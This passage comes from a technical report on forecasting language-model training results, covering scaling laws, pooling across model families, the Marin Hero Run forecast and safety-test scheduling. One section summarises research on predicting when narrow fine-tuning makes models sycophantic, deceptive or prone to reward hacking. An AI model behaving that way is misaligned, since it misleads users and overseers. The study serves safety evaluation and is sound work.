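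A developer who has trained only one size can't separate the floor from the size term, because $N$ is the same at every checkpoint and the two add up to a constant. Borrowing $A$ and $\alpha$ from another family makes it possible to separate them. Suppose fitting a 1-billion-parameter model's checkpoints gives a constant of 2.20, and the borrowed values give a size term of 0.35 at 1 billion parameters and 0.18 at 7 billion. The floor is then 1.85, and a 7-billion-parameter model should have a loss 0.17 lower than the 1-billion-parameter model's at every token count.

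Choshen and colleagues took $A$ and $\alpha$ from an earlier study by Muennighoff and colleagues and estimated the other constants separately for each family. With checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, they predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter version to within 1%. The same method did badly on OPT, where its error for the 175-billion-parameter model was 37% when they extrapolated from 8.7 billion parameters, 25% from 13 billion and 15% from 30 billion. The increase from 30 to 175 billion is roughly sixfold, slightly less than OLMo's sevenfold increase, so the increase in size alone doesn't explain the difference in error. A forecaster also couldn't have detected the problem from the small model's checkpoints, because checkpoints of a single size contain no information about $A$ or $\alpha$.

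It is surprising that borrowing works at all, because the fitted constants differ widely between families. Part of the reason may be that $A$ and $\alpha$ vary together. Choshen and colleagues found that their ratio is similar across families. If $A = r\alpha$ with the same $r$ everywhere, the size term becomes

$$\frac{e^{A}}{N^{\alpha}} = \left(\frac{e^{r}}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

which has only one constant left to estimate for each family.

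The best error they typically obtained was about 4% of the loss. They consider this close to the limit, because retraining the same model from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5%. The laws clearly improve on the baseline of assuming that the large model would be no better than the best smaller one, which gave an average error of 18%. But an error of 4% is still too large for many uses. At a loss of 2.5, it comes to 0.10 nats, and lowering the loss from 2.50 to 2.40 raises accuracy by 12 points on the logistic curve used earlier.

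Choshen and colleagues found that scaling laws were much more accurate when fitted to intermediate checkpoints as well as final losses, provided that roughly the first 10% of each run was discarded. This is a practical reason to include checkpoints, which Magnusson and colleagues left out. A checkpoint that hasn't had a cooldown is a biased stand-in for a finished model, but in these data the benefit of the extra points evidently outweighed the bias. Because one outlier model can ruin a fit, many small, partly trained models often gave a better law than a few large ones.

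A developer can also skip the small models and train the target for a while. Choshen and colleagues found that this usually gives a reliable estimate of the final loss from about a third of the way through training, so borrowing is most useful before that point. Their test of borrowed constants doesn't measure how much partial pooling would help, because it fixed $A$ and $\alpha$ at the other family's values, which amounts to giving the new family's own data no weight.

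### The Marin Hero Run

Li and Liu's forecast of the Marin Hero Run is a stricter test because they saved it before the outcomes existed, on 25 August 2026, about five hours ahead of the next evaluation. But the timestamp comes from their own version-control system, not an independent registry, and they settled the scoring rules only after the first two results had arrived. They then scored the forecast on 14 later measurements of the model's loss on Paloma, a standard collection of test texts.

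| Method | Data | Mean error in nats |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | four ladder models and the run's first 3.84% | 0.0216 |
| Marin's scaling law | four ladder models | 0.0576 |
| TabPFN | four ladder models | 0.0788 |

Marin's law works separately at each stage of training. To predict the loss 10% of the way through, it takes the losses of the four ladder models when each was 10% of the way through its own run, fits

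$$L = 1.5 + A \cdot C^{-\alpha}$$

to them, and extends the curve to the large model's compute $C$. The ladder models have between 1.6 and 27.7 billion parameters, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the prediction as based on runs 300 times smaller.

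Small errors in the exponent matter over such a distance. The last loss that Li and Liu scored was 2.25, which is 0.75 above the assumed floor. If the law fits the largest ladder model exactly but its exponent is off by 0.013, the predicted gap above the floor changes by a factor of $300^{0.013}$, or about 8%. This shifts the predicted loss by 0.06 nats, roughly the law's actual mean error.

A few measurements of the large model's actual loss correct much of this error. Adding five of them cut TabPFN's error by 73%. Comparing that result with Marin's law is less meaningful, because the law used no data from the large model's run, and TabPFN did worse than the law when both used only the ladder. A fairer comparison would shift the law's curve to pass through the five measurements, which might remove much of the law's error.

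Li and Liu say that their test doesn't isolate the benefit of the ladder, and they give no score for a forecast from the run's own data alone. The ladder probably helped. In Tea Leaves, LC-PFN, which uses only a run's own curve, had a skill of about 0.24 after the first 5% of training. But those were different runs, so that figure doesn't carry over to the Hero Run.

The forecast's 90% intervals contained all 14 outcomes, but all 14 came from one run. The intervals were also wide for predictions further ahead. Li and Liu predicted a loss of 2.031 at the end of training, with an interval from 1.850 to 2.455. The loss was already 2.25 at the last scored measurement, so the model could have stopped improving there and still finished inside the interval.

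That last measurement came 14.61% of the way through training. When Li and Liu checked the public log on 24 September, it listed the run as crashed. W&B's *Why is my run showing as crashed* explains that the logging service applies this label when it stops receiving signals from the training program, which a lost connection can cause. Training continued, and Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the model finished pretraining on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens. At an even pace from 25 August, training would have been about 44% complete by 24 September, so the log entry had probably stopped updating weeks earlier.

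Any score for the final forecast will be hard to interpret because the team made changes during the run. Dial lists two changes to the data mixture and two increases in the length of text the model processes at once, from about 4,000 to 65,000 tokens. Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's full-time engineers, had announced that it would keep improving the model and called its own prediction a lower bound on performance. If the final loss is below 2.031, either the forecast was too pessimistic or the changes improved the model.

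Marin's earlier forecasts from smaller models were accurate. Dial reports that two previous models with the same general design finished within 1% of their target losses. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the Delphi scaling laws had an error of 0.2% for models 300 times larger. The Hero Run law's mean error of 0.0576 is about 2.5% of the loss, but that error is for the early part of a run, while the other figures are for finished models.

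Some of this predictability is by design. Dial writes that a substantial departure from the earlier models would have meant giving up their evidence of stability, so it needed a larger benefit to justify it. Forecasts for an unfamiliar design are likely to have larger errors. The ladder also helped the team find a problem before the large run began. Huxiu reports that unusual gradients in the small models led the team to add a stabilising term to the training objective.

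### Own data, other runs or both

In the Delphi backtest, Li and Liu used 81 smaller runs to forecast the losses of seven larger runs of 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOPs. They revealed the first 20%, 50% or 80% of each larger run and averaged the forecast error over the rest.

| Forecast | After 20% | After 50% | After 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.173 | 0.114 | 0.163 |
| Power law from the run's own data, with a fixed floor | 0.082 | 0.078 | 0.116 |
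| TabPFN from other runs | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0.063 |
| TabPFN from both | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) from both | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.018 |

After 20% of training, the forecast's skill is 0.53 using only the run's own data, 0.67 using only other runs, and 0.85 using both. Using both reduced the error by 56% compared with using other runs alone, and by 69% compared with the power law, which used only the run's own data. Only the 69% reduction measures the value of borrowing, but it also includes the effect of switching from a power law to TabPFN. Testing TabPFN with only the run's own data would separate the two effects.

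The learning rate schedule probably explains why the other runs helped so much. The Delphi recipe keeps the learning rate constant for a long stretch, then lowers it in a cooldown at the end. The last-value forecast is worse after 80% of training than after 50%, as we would expect if much of the remaining fall in loss happens during the cooldown. A power law fitted before the cooldown can't predict that fall, but the finished smaller runs show how large it tends to be. Forecasts for the Hero Run may benefit less from this information, because its learning rate falls steadily from the end of warm-up, so even its early measurements reflect some of the decline.

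The choice of method seems to matter less than the data. XGBoost did slightly better than TabPFN in forecasts made after 20% of training, and had less than half TabPFN's error after 80%. But TabPFN did better when forecasting the final loss from other runs alone, with a mean error of 0.009 nats compared with 0.128 for XGBoost. In that test, TabPFN corrected a scaling law fitted to the smaller runs. Its error rose to 0.053 without the law, and the law alone had an error of 0.149.

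The results also varied widely between runs. Observing the first 20% improved TabPFN's forecast for only four of the seven runs, and observing the first half improved it for only three. The mean error fell because some of the improvements were large. Six of the seven runs repeat two models with different random seeds, so the test covers only three different settings. Forecasts from other runs became less accurate as the target run's compute moved further from theirs. For the final loss, the error was 0.005 to 0.006 nats at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs but 0.032 at 10²³, and the last figure comes from a single run.

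### Related runs as examples

A language model can use other runs in its forecast without a statistical model of the group if the prompt includes their curves. GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.66 on Tea Leaves loss curves without related runs. The 39% reduction in error mentioned earlier would raise a skill of 0.66 to about 0.79. Giving the models a programming environment and literature search instead of related runs improved their forecasts little.

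Zhao and colleagues selected related runs by their settings, whereas earlier work on retrieval for forecasting selected them by the shape of the curve. Settings are the better guide when an important change is still to come. For example, two runs may have nearly the same loss for the first 20% of training, though only one will lower its learning rate in the second half (a cooldown). A search by shape would rank them equally as examples for a third run with a planned cooldown. A search by settings would pick the one with a cooldown, and the forecaster could then subtract that run's later fall in loss from the new run's current loss.

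Li and Liu used TabPFN on DataDecide to predict the final losses of models with 750 million and 1 billion parameters, without any data from those runs. Their results show that having the right examples can matter a lot.

| Records given to TabPFN | Mean error in nats |
|---|---|
| Smaller DataDecide models, labelled by data recipe | 0.018 |
| The same models without the recipe labels | 0.112 |
| Runs from two other projects | 0.112 |

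Without labels for the data recipe, DataDecide's own records were no more useful than records from unrelated projects. The recipe accounts for 99% of the variation in loss among DataDecide models of the same size, and the labeled records helped because they showed its effect. A large archive of past runs will therefore be of little help in comparing two datasets if nobody recorded which dataset each run used.

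With good records, other runs can be enough to choose settings before training starts. Li and Liu tested this on a Delphi sweep of 3,737 runs covering 24 combinations of model width, batch size and number of tokens. They hid all the results for one combination at a time and ranked its optimiser settings using the other 23. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.97. On the 23 of the 24 combinations that had enough trials, the setting TabPFN chose had a loss only 0.004 nats above the best one tried. All the runs come from one project with one recipe, and Li and Liu caution that lower prediction error doesn't by itself prove that the method saves compute.

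A forecasting model can also be trained on past runs. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter language model on public runs, including their settings and descriptions. It matched the best general-purpose model on loss curves but not on reward curves, although its training data still contained links to test runs, which may have helped it somewhat. The result is useful for a developer who can't send private logs to an outside company.

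Zhao and colleagues also examined the progress of AI agents working on research tasks, and found that groups of runs can be predictable even when single runs aren't. Their forecasts for a single attempt were no better than using its latest score as the forecast. By considering all the attempts at each task together, however, they could rank the tasks by how much improvement was still to come, with a rank correlation of 0.72. A developer could use such a ranking to decide which tasks deserve more compute.

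### Weaker models as evidence about safety

Fine-tuning a model on data with a narrow flaw can make it misbehave much more broadly. For example, a model trained to flatter users about their business plans might also become more deceptive. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether a forecaster can predict such effects before fine-tuning. The forecaster uses the training data, the model's behaviour before fine-tuning and results from other models, but no checkpoints from the fine-tuning run.

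They fine-tuned 17 models on selections from 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each kind, the model answered 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times each. Every question had one misaligned option. A failure counted as emerging if the model chose that option significantly more often than before fine-tuning and the increase was larger than harmless training data usually caused in that model. The test used the five most capable models and datasets that the trained forecasters had not seen. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases.

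Weak-model transfer gives a language model a table of results from weaker models fine-tuned on the same dataset. Borrowing these results is reasonable because Chen and colleagues found that the dataset affected the outcome more than the model or the kind of failure did. A simpler version predicts a failure if that failure emerged in most of the other models trained on the dataset.

Chen and colleagues' own method forecast better than both versions, without using any results from the dataset in question. A language model scores the training data on how coherently it encourages the failure and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A logistic regression then combines these scores with the target model's failure rate before fine-tuning and with how often that kind of failure emerged in weaker models trained on other data. This method also borrows from weaker models, since their results provide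 this base rate and the regression's weights.

The method's AUROC (called ROC-AUC in the reward-hacking example) was 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. It correctly ordered about 25,200 of the 31,445 possible pairs of one of the 95 cases in which the failure emerged and one of the 331 in which it did not. Language models given only a sample of the training data and a description of the task scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

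An AUROC of 0.80 is not enough for a reliable alarm. Under the assumptions of the reward-hacking example, an alarm that catches 76 of the 95 failures would also go off in about 120 of the other cases, so about six in ten alarms would be false.

AUROC, like rank correlation, doesn't measure whether the stated probabilities are right. The Brier score does. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the failure emerged, 0 if not), so lower is better. The regression scored 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four inputs in its prompt, ranked the cases about as well as the regression (AUROC 0.785), but its Brier score was 0.206. That is worse than forecasting 22%, the share of cases in which failures emerged, every time, which would have scored 0.173.

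In weak-model transfer, a prompted language model turned the table of results into a probability, while the rival method used a trained regression. Some of the difference between the two methods may come from this step, which makes it difficult to judge how much the weaker models' results help. Adding those results to the regression as a fifth input would be a better test.

The model's own failure rate before fine-tuning, used alone, had an AUROC of 0.41, slightly worse than guessing. This rate is the closest equivalent here to a last-value forecast, but the target is a rise in failures rather than their level, so a high starting rate doesn't necessarily mean a high risk of an increase. The result is still consistent with the earlier finding that scores from before fine-tuning are weak predictors of specific weaknesses afterwards.

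The 426 cases are also not independent, because they come from only 27 fine-tuned models, each tested for up to 16 kinds of failure, and data that cause one failure often cause others. Chen and colleagues calculated their standard error of about 0.03 by resampling the cases as if they were independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. They used datasets of about 1,000 examples, and their multiple-choice questions may not reflect how a model behaves in long conversations. They suggest forecasting from early checkpoints, during pretraining or reinforcement learning, as future work.

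## Checking whether the other models are comparable

Partial pooling assumes that the models in a group are exchangeable. For their slopes $b_1, \dots, b_J$, this means that reordering them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged:

$$p(b_1, \dots, b_J) = p(b_{\pi(1)}, \dots, b_{\pi(J)}) \quad \text{for every reordering } \pi.$$

The distribution describes what the forecaster knows before seeing any scores. The models' slopes may differ greatly from one another, as long as nothing the forecaster knows in advance suggests which models will have the steep ones.

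### Accounting for known differences

Suppose models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters gained 1.1, 1.9, 3.1 and 3.9 points per doubling of compute, and a developer wants to estimate the slope of a 16-billion-parameter run. The larger models improved faster, so the new run isn't exchangeable with the other four. The developer can still borrow from them by writing

$$b_j = \mu + \gamma x_j + u_j,$$

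where $x_j$ is the number of doublings in model size, and assuming only that the remainders $u_j$ are exchangeable.

Suppose the new run's own slope is 5.2, with a standard error of 1.5. If the developer ignores size, pooling this slope with the group's average of 2.5 and spread of 1.2 gives 3.6. A straight line through the group's four slopes predicts 4.9 at 16 billion parameters, and the slopes scatter so little around this line that the pooled estimate is also 4.9. For simplicity, these figures treat the four slopes as exact. The estimate of 4.9 assumes that the trend continues beyond the largest model in the group.

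The same approach works for data. In Li and Liu's DataDecide test, labelling each model's data recipe greatly reduced the error. The evidence for compute is more mixed. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of public models that had been fine-tuned or otherwise post-trained. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below at a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, usually three months later.

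On four of the benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models exceeded the boundary too often, most clearly in the earliest comparison. Taking compute into account reduced the average error in this share from 3.6 to 2.2 points. An error of 2 points can mean that 4% of models exceed the boundary, twice the expected 2%. The boundary describes the best models at each level of compute, so it may stay stable even if typical models change.

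Loss can also make different model families comparable. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measured how closely models' predictions matched the words people chose to complete sentences. Picozzi fitted a formula relating this match to predictive accuracy, using only Pythia models and checkpoints. Without refitting, the formula predicted the results of OLMo checkpoints and five other models with a correlation of 0.76, which is useful but leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained.

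### When pooling makes a forecast worse

A forecaster can never account for every difference, so it helps to know how large a difference pooling can tolerate. Suppose the new model's true slope lies a distance $d$ from the group average. With weight $w$ on the run's own slope, the expected squared error of the pooled estimate is

$$(1-w)^2 d^2 + w^2 s^2,$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the run's own slope. Using that slope alone gives an expected squared error of $s^2$. Pooling is therefore better only if

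$$(1-w)^2 d^2 < (1-w^2)\, s^2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d^2 < s^2 \, \frac{1+w}{1-w}.$$

With the usual weight, $w = t^2/(t^2+s^2)$, the fraction equals $(s^2 + 2t^2)/s^2$, and the condition becomes

$$d^2 < s^2 + 2t^2.$$

In the earlier example of partial pooling, the spread between models was $t = 1$ point per doubling. Early in the run, when $s = 3$, pooling helps if the model's true slope is within $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$ points of the group average. Later, when $s = 1$, the limit is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ points.

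| Distance from the group average | Typical error of the pooled slope, early (own slope: 3.0) | Typical error of the pooled slope, later (own slope: 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

If the slopes are exchangeable and follow a normal distribution with a spread of 1, only about one model in 1,100 is far enough from the average for pooling to increase its error early on, and about one in twelve is later. Pooling is then a sensible choice at both points. But if a model comes from a different population and its slope is 4 points from the average, pooling increases the error by 20% early on and doubles it later. With more data, the weight on the run's own slope approaches 1 and the extra error from pooling disappears.

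Underestimating the spread makes this problem worse. When $s = 1$, an assumed spread of 0.3 lowers the limit from 1.7 to 1.1 points.

### Differences in recipe

Zhao and colleagues tested how much accuracy a forecaster loses when the most similar runs are missing from its data. One of their forecasters was NCPL, a neural network that uses a run's numeric settings to correct a scaling law's prediction. They retrained it on past runs in three ways: with other runs from the test run's own sweep, without that sweep, and without any runs from the same source. They did the same with two simpler methods, one that copies the past runs whose early curves look most similar and one that uses the average shape of past curves.

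| Forecaster | Skill with its own sweep | Own sweep withheld | Whole source withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCPL | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Most similar past curves | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Average past curve | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| LC-PFN, which uses no past runs | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

All three methods beat LC-PFN when they had runs from the same sweep, and all three did worse without those runs. NCPL scored higher when more data was missing, which is odd. But for three of the five groups of test runs, the training data never contained any runs from the same source, so the two versions of NCPL differed only by chance. Averaging the two versions' errors in those groups gives a skill of 0.37 with the sweep withheld and 0.39 with the source withheld. Withholding the sweep therefore does reduce skill, but 0.28 probably overstates the loss.

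The most extreme case was a set of 100 fine-tuning runs from a single sweep. Of the 71 past runs available for this group, 69 belonged to the same sweep. Copying similar curves gave an error of 0.004 nats with those 69 runs, but 0.214 with only the other two, more than twice the error from repeating the last value (0.097).

Runs from other sweeps can be comparable if they come from the same project. On Marin's pretraining runs, copying similar curves from Marin's other sweeps gave an error of 0.165 nats, compared with 0.252 for LC-PFN. The error rose to 0.354 when the curves came from other projects.

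Language models that receive past runs as examples also depend on how similar those runs are to the one being forecast. Zhao and colleagues searched for related runs by the text of their settings. The examples they found cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 81% when they could come from the same sweep and by 42% when they could not. Examples chosen at random cut it by 3%, which could be chance.

Adding data from the wrong kind of run can also make forecasts worse. Zhao and colleagues increased the training data of their own 9-billion-parameter forecaster from 918 to 8,727 runs, mostly by adding pretraining runs. Its skill on reward curves fell from −0.08 to −0.64. With descriptions of the runs included, its skill fell less, from −0.03 to −0.32. A larger archive of runs therefore may not improve forecasts of a reinforcement-learning run.

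### Differences in post-training

Two models with the same pretraining can score very differently after fine-tuning, and the size of the difference depends on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models scored close to the best post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, but far behind them on difficult mathematics and instruction following. A forecaster can therefore reasonably group pretrained and post-trained models together for MMLU-Pro, but not for the other two.

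Developers also differ in how much they prepare a model for the kinds of questions in benchmarks. For example, they may include many multiple-choice questions or school mathematics problems in the training data, without using any actual test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) called this practice "training on the test task". They found that newer models did better on popular benchmarks than older models with the same training compute. The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same task-related examples before testing them.

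Test preparation matters for a forecast because it often comes at a particular stage of training. Suppose the models in a group gain 2 points per doubling of compute, and the new run follows that trend closely until midtraining. If its developer then adds exam-like questions that the other models never saw, its score may jump by 10 points. A forecaster could not predict this jump from the other models' scores or from the run's own earlier scores.

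Fine-tuning a copy of every checkpoint on the same examples makes the scores more comparable, but it takes extra compute. It also changes the forecast to one of the model's score after that fine-tuning, which may differ from the released model's score.

### Differences between generations

Even a carefully chosen group of comparison models becomes less useful as models change. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) measures how quickly this can happen. It compares finished models rather than checkpoints, but it also uses older models to calibrate predictions about newer ones.

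One paper tests whether a model's ability on hard questions can be estimated from how it solves easy ones. A language model judge reads two correct solutions and chooses the one that seems to come from the more capable model. The method then uses reference models of known ability to convert these choices into an ability score. For models released in early 2026, the accuracy of the estimates on science questions depended strongly on how old the reference models were.

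| Reference models | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Early 2025 | 0.47 | 0.7 |
| 2023 | 10.39 | 3.2 |

Errors are measured on the study's ability scale. In its worked example, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, has an ability of 0.01 and the much stronger GLM-5.2 has 1.71, so a typical error of 3.2 is nearly twice the difference between them.

The study also used fixed sets of references to predict both older and newer models. The squared error averaged 0.14 for models one half-year period away and 0.59 for those two periods away, with no clear difference between predicting forwards and backwards. This suggests that the error comes from the difference between generations rather than from something specific to newer models.

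A change in training method can have the same effect within six months. In early 2025, the targets included the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. On mathematics, the squared error was 6.20 for five of these models and 0.24 for three models of the older type. The predictions for the reasoning models were all 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Hiding the written reasoning from the judge reduced the squared error only to 3.37.

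Pooling may be part of the cause, since it pulls each estimate towards the average ability of the references. The study doesn't measure how much this contributed. However, methods without that pull can have much larger errors. On the same mathematics task, a regression on simple features, such as the length of the reasoning, had a squared error of 578, compared with 3.41 for predicting the references' average. The regression presumably extrapolated badly because some feature values were far outside the references' range.

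### Changed tests and missing data

A group's trend may also be based on a different version of the test. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined this for the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is how long a human would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR has revised its set of tasks, and seven models have results on both versions.

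Costa estimated that a doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponds to a factor of $2^{1.206} \approx 2.3$ on the new one. It would still be a doubling if the new version had changed every horizon by the same factor. By this estimate, a trend that doubled every 7 months on the old version would double every 5.8 months on the new one (95% interval 5.0 to 6.9), without any change in the models. The estimate uses only seven models and treats the old measurements as exact, which tends to make the exponent too low.

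The conclusion can also depend on the scale. Costa compared six models on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. In log odds, a gain on one test corresponded to a gain of about the same size on the other (a ratio of 0.98), but in percentage points the ratio was 1.31. A forecaster who applies a slope from one version to the other therefore has to choose a scale. It is better to run both versions on the same checkpoints, chosen to cover the full range of scores. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in slope would take 23 to 31 models measured on both versions.

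Missing data can also bias a group. In Costa's sample of 62 models, estimates of training compute exist for all 35 open models (those with public parameters) but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones, and for none of the closed models released in 2026. METR's horizons exist for 26 of the closed models and none of the open ones. Only seven models, all closed, have both numbers, so a slope of horizon against compute has to come from them. These seven are included because enough happened to be public to estimate their compute, and a forecaster has little reason to consider a new closed model exchangeable with them.

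METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, so a flaw in its tasks could affect most of them. Averaging over more models would not remove such an error. The audit is a single-author preprint with a hand-picked sample, so its percentages may not hold for public evaluations in general.

### Differences between random seeds

Models can differ even if their developers use identical settings, because the random seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the training data. PolyPythias, a 2025 project by van der Wal and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence from Pythia. They trained models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which made ten runs per size including the original. The runs generally developed in very similar ways, but a few were outliers.

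Seed variation sets a minimum for the spread between models. If seeds and settings affect the slope independently, then

$$t^2 = t_{\text{seed}}^2 + t_{\text{settings}}^2.$$

If seeds alone produce a spread of 0.5 points per doubling and settings produce a spread of 1, the total spread is about 1.1. Small groups of models often give an estimated spread of zero, which a developer can rule out by using the results of even one low-compute run repeated with several seeds.

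Variation between seeds also makes it harder to tell whether two recipes differ. With a seed spread of 0.5, the slopes of two runs would typically differ by about 0.7 from chance alone. A developer who trained each recipe once could easily put comparable runs in separate groups.

### Checks a forecaster can make

Before the run starts, the forecaster can backtest the group by forecasting each completed model's scores with and without data from the others. If the new run comes from a new family or sweep, the forecaster should hold out a whole family or sweep at a time to avoid leakage from closely related models.

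The test is weak when there are few families. Pooling could easily do better in four families out of five by luck, because it would win in at least four about 19% of the time even if the two methods were equally good. The size of the errors therefore matters as well as the number of wins.

The test also can't reveal a feature of the new model that no existing model shares. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* chose its judges by leaving out one reference model at a time, but this gave no protection when reasoning models arrived, because the reference models predated them. A written comparison of data, architecture, learning-rate schedule and post-training is still necessary.

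Once the run has some checkpoints, the forecaster can compare its slope $\hat b$ with the group average $\mu$. If the model belongs to the group and $\mu$ is known, the difference divided by its standard deviation,

$$z = \frac{\hat b - \mu}{\sqrt{s^2 + t^2}},$$

should lie between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. With $s = 3$ and $t = 1$, only a difference of more than 6.2 points would be suspicious at the 5% level. But pooling already does harm when the true difference exceeds 3.3 points. If the true difference is 4 points, the check detects it only 23% of the time. Later, with $s = 1$, it detects the same difference 89% of the time.

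An early slope similar to the other models' is only weak evidence that a run is comparable to them. Loss usually gives a more precise comparison than benchmark accuracy. If the run's loss is higher or lower than theirs, that can show that the run differs in some way, but it doesn't prove that the slope will differ too.

If the forecaster doubts that the group is comparable but has no clear reason to reject it, widening the spread $t$ is a reasonable compromise. Raising $t$ from 1 to 3 when $s = 1$ increases the weight on the run's own slope from 0.5 to 0.9, and the limit on $d$ from 1.7 to 4.4 points. But the wider spread can make the forecast much less accurate if the model was comparable after all. For a model exactly at the group average, the typical error rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

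A heavy-tailed distribution is often better, because it allows for a few unusual models without treating every model as unusual. In this example, the forecaster could replace the normal distribution of slopes with a Student t distribution that has three degrees of freedom and a scale of 1.

| Run's own slope | Its standard error | Pooled slope, normal distribution | Pooled slope, Student t |
|---|---|---|---|
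| 4 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 1 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

With the Student t distribution, the forecast mostly follows the run's own slope when that slope is precise and far from the group average of 2. When the slope is imprecise, as in the last row, both distributions give a forecast close to the group average, so changing the distribution can't make up for the lack of data early in a run.

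If the other models aren't comparable, the forecaster should go back to forecasting from the run's own history and report a range wide enough to reflect the uncertainty. That may mean waiting for more checkpoints before making a long-range forecast. The other models may still help in choosing between runs. In a simulation, Zhao and colleagues found that an error shared by every run in a sweep lowers the forecast's skill without changing the order of the runs.

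### The comparison rule in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has its own test of comparability. A company can skip the independent external evaluation that the Code otherwise requires for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to that risk. The Code is voluntary, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

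The new model has to meet three conditions. First, the company must not foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. Third, it must have no known differences in architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, uses or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. The company must also know enough about the reference model and allow a safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

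This rule is stricter than exchangeability in one respect, because a model that is clearly more capable than the reference fails the test even if it belongs to the same family. This gives some protection against outdated references, since a new model that is much stronger than an old reference should score higher and so fail, unless the benchmark is too easy to separate them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites a review that found signs of this problem, called saturation, in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

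Training on the test task can make the comparison unsafe by understating the new model's capability. If the reference model was trained on questions like those in the benchmark and the new model wasn't, the new model may score lower but be just as capable, or more so, after a user fine-tunes it. The condition on known differences covers this case only if the company has recorded how it trained both models and considers the difference relevant.

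The benchmark condition also requires a large enough test. In the earlier example (200 questions, 30% correct), the standard error of the difference was 4.6 points, so a new model with the same score as the reference could easily be several points better. To show with 95% confidence that the new model is less than 3 points better, the company would need equal scores on about 1,300 questions per model, or fewer if both models answer the same questions. The company must also use the same version of the test for both models, under the same conditions.

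The rule compares the scores of particular models, so a model retrained with a new seed needs its own test, even if the recipe is identical. Later checkpoints also need their own tests. Two models with equal scores now can have scores that change at different rates, so a model that meets the conditions halfway through training may no longer meet them at release.

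## Deciding when to test and when to raise an alarm

Developers can't run a full safety test on every checkpoint. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on members' practices by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI companies, says automated comparisons with earlier models take days. For a model near a threshold of concern, tests of specific dangerous skills can take up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results need follow-up. A forecast can help a developer decide which checkpoints need a full test.

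### From a forecast to a decision

Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model's success rate on a set of dangerous tasks passes 50%, and only a full test can measure that rate properly. Based on cheaper tests of earlier checkpoints, the developer forecasts a rate of 42% for the next one, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the checkpoint is over the threshold is

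$$P(\text{crossing}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{50 - 42}{5}\right) = 1 - \Phi(1.6) \approx 5.5\%,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

If missing a crossing is a loss equal to 30 full tests, and the chance of a crossing is 0.055, then skipping the test has an expected loss of 0.055 × 30, or about 1.6 tests, which is more than the one test needed to check. The test is worth running whenever the chance of a crossing is above 1/30, or about 3.3%.

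| Standard deviation of the forecast | Chance of crossing | Expected cost of skipping, in full tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.4% | 0.1 | skip |
| 5 points | 5.5% | 1.6 | test |
| 8 points | 15.9% | 4.8 | test |

If the true standard deviation is 5 but the developer believes it is 3, the developer wrongly skips the test, even though the central forecast is 42% in both cases.

The decision also depends on how bad a missed crossing is relative to running a test, which is a judgement. If a missed crossing is as bad as running 300 tests, testing is worthwhile when the chance of a crossing is above 0.33%, and even the overconfident forecast (0.38%) narrowly justifies a test. The Forum likewise notes that developers may prefer to test too many models, because missing a harmful ability has worse consequences than running an extra test. A less reliable test raises the break-even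 chance. If the full test detects only 80% of crossings, that chance rises from 3.3% to 4.2% at the original ratio of harm between a missed crossing and a test.

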